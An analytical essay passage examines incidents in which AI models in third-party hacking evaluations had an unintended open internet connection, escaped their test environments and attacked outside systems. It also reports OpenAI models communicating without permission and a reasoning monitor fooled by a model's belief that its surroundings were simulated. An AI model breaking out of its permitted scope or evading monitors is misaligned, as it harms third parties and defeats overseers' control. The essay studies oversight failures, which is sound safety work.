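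Anthropic's evaluation prompt told the models they had no internet access, but Irregular's configuration determined whether that was true. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. It adds that either could have caught the problem by testing the connections beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. The companies' statements do not specify who was responsible for these checks. Meta's spokesperson attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular.

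Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives more detail about the company's own part. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

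A small random sample is unlikely to catch something this rare. Anthropic eventually found seven affected runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 52% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and some of them went beyond the systems they were allowed to use. According to OpenAI, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute caught its problem much faster than Anthropic, whose earliest incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

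The institute both ran and monitored the test, so it couldn't rely on anyone else to monitor it. But it also had other reasons to watch, because it knew the connection was open and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident only four days before the test began. The comparison therefore can't show that having a single responsible party made the difference.

### Whether the same fault recurred

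Irregular says the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario. It told CNN that Meta's case was the same issue as Anthropic's and told Axios that Google's involved the same security issues. But Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario.

Both accounts could be partly right if one wrong network setting applied to several scenarios and the clash of names affected only one. If somebody repeated the mistake for each scenario, there were several opportunities to catch it. The published statements don't show which happened. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language that made several break-ins sound like one incident, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Irregular's post also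 doesn't give the total number of incidents.

The open connection affected four developers that otherwise tested their models separately. This is a common-mode failure, which Sagan warned about in nuclear security. Unlike the broken grader in the common-fault model, the connection let models out of a test and did not necessarily hide their flaws from testers.

### What a search of old transcripts can find and miss

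Anthropic identified its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, although the oldest dated from April. It had kept transcripts of the runs, so it could check them for an open connection even though nobody had been looking for one at the time of the tests.

Anthropic's first search was incomplete. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the assessment, the first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. It relied on an AI agent to look through the records and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic had searched only transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online, so its mistaken belief about which tests were sealed also limited where it looked.

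Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. The outside review therefore helped uncover a problem before it began. Perhaps staff took more care because METR would see the material. They may also have found the transcripts simply because they had to collect everything in one place.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This result does not show how many milder cases there were.

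Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew what these incidents looked like, so it may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts could also introduce a shared weakness. Anthropic tested separate monitors that read the models' reasoning, and they would have missed one of the known incidents because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

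Central logs are also hard to monitor during tests. Irregular says that a model in a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker, so ordinary monitoring software flags legitimate actions. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At one in 10,000, a monitor that caught every real case but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use too long.

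Logs help most when they show which configuration each run used. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that customers ask whether an evaluator could identify, months later, which of their runs had used a faulty setup. Without that record, a developer would have to guess which transcripts to search, as Anthropic did.

### Misplaced reliance or ordinary error

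These incidents may have happened because each party assumed another had verified the environment. Anthropic's mention of a misunderstanding supports this explanation, as does Irregular's plan for a clearer process to agree on each test's setup with its customers. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run.

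However, a misunderstanding is different from free-riding. The same source described these evaluations as typically internet-enabled, so Irregular's staff may have seen an open connection and thought it was intentional. Two careful parties could have made the same mistake if they had different ideas of what the test required.

The incidents could also be ordinary configuration errors that would have happened no matter who was responsible. Anthropic found misconfigurations in its own internal evaluation environments, where no contractor was involved, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. During a freeze on changes that began in April, it also found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using for training. Such mistakes are evidently common even inside one company. However, several teams within Anthropic may have relied on each other to catch them, so these findings don't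 rule out reliance as a cause.

Irregular says the incidents were rare and appeared late in long runs, which makes it easier to believe that competent people missed them. That doesn't explain why nobody noticed the open connection, which was presumably there from the start of each affected run. One attempt to reach an outside website from inside the environment would probably have revealed it. An ordinary error could have left the connection open, and it may have stayed open for months because people relied on others to catch it.

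Several kinds of evidence could help to separate these explanations:

- Contracts and setup documents would show whether anyone had the job of testing the isolation, and whether the parties agreed on what it should be.
- Records of checks would show whether a developer tested outsourced environments less often than equally risky ones of its own.
- Messages from before July would show whether anyone had noticed odd traffic and left it for someone else to investigate.
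- Error rates for environments with one responsible party and with several would show whether shared responsibility makes faults more common or longer-lasting.

The companies' reports contain little of this. Anthropic's admission that it had especially neglected third-party evaluations comes closest to the second kind. But a developer may watch a contractor's tests less closely either because it trusts the contractor or because the logs are harder to get, and Anthropic did not say in its post which reason applied.

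In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He wrote that the company's earlier reply had not addressed this. He also noted that, according to OpenAI, one of its internal teams had seen OpenAI models communicating without permission in late May, before the Hugging Face incident, but nobody had escalated the matter. The OpenAI case is closer to that of several teams inside one developer, though Casar doesn't say whether the team expected others to deal with it.

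METR may be able to learn more about Anthropic's case. Its agreement with the company covers an initial eight weeks and includes access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with METR, so it can ask them what they thought Irregular had checked.

Anthropic's new rules should help whichever explanation is correct. It has asked outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, and to run a monitor that stops the test if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. This makes it clear who should do the checking, but Anthropic still can't see how carefully a partner does it. It could find out by occasionally asking a partner to check a harmless mock environment with a deliberately open connection. Irregular has taken the simpler step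 of cutting off internet access for all the models it tests, Semafor reports. That removes this particular risk but makes the tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

### What a collection of failures leaves out

All these cases became public because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often environments fail. METR (2026) mentions in a security update that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of models hacking third parties. An organisation that finds no problems may publish only a sentence like that, or may not report the result.

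The incident reports also can't show whether separate environments would have been safer. Suppose each of four developers uses its own environment, and each environment has a 10% chance of a serious fault. On average, 0.4 developers will be affected, and there is a 34% chance that at least one will be. If all four share one environment with the same risk, the average is still 0.4, but either all of them are affected or none are. A fault that affects four companies at once attracts more attention than four separate faults spread over several years, even if the total harm is the same.

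Sharing environments may also have limited the damage. Once Irregular knew about the fault, it could disable the affected evaluation and warn its other customers within days. If the four developers had used separate environments, each would have had to find its own fault, and Google, Meta and OpenAI might have taken much longer than Anthropic did.

Incident reports cover only the failures of a shared tool. If Irregular's isolation controls stopped models from reaching the internet in thousands of other runs, those successes are missing from the companies' accounts. Developers could start to count them. Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test environment and alerts a person. Counting these blocks and the breaches that still got through would give a first estimate of how often the shared safeguard works.
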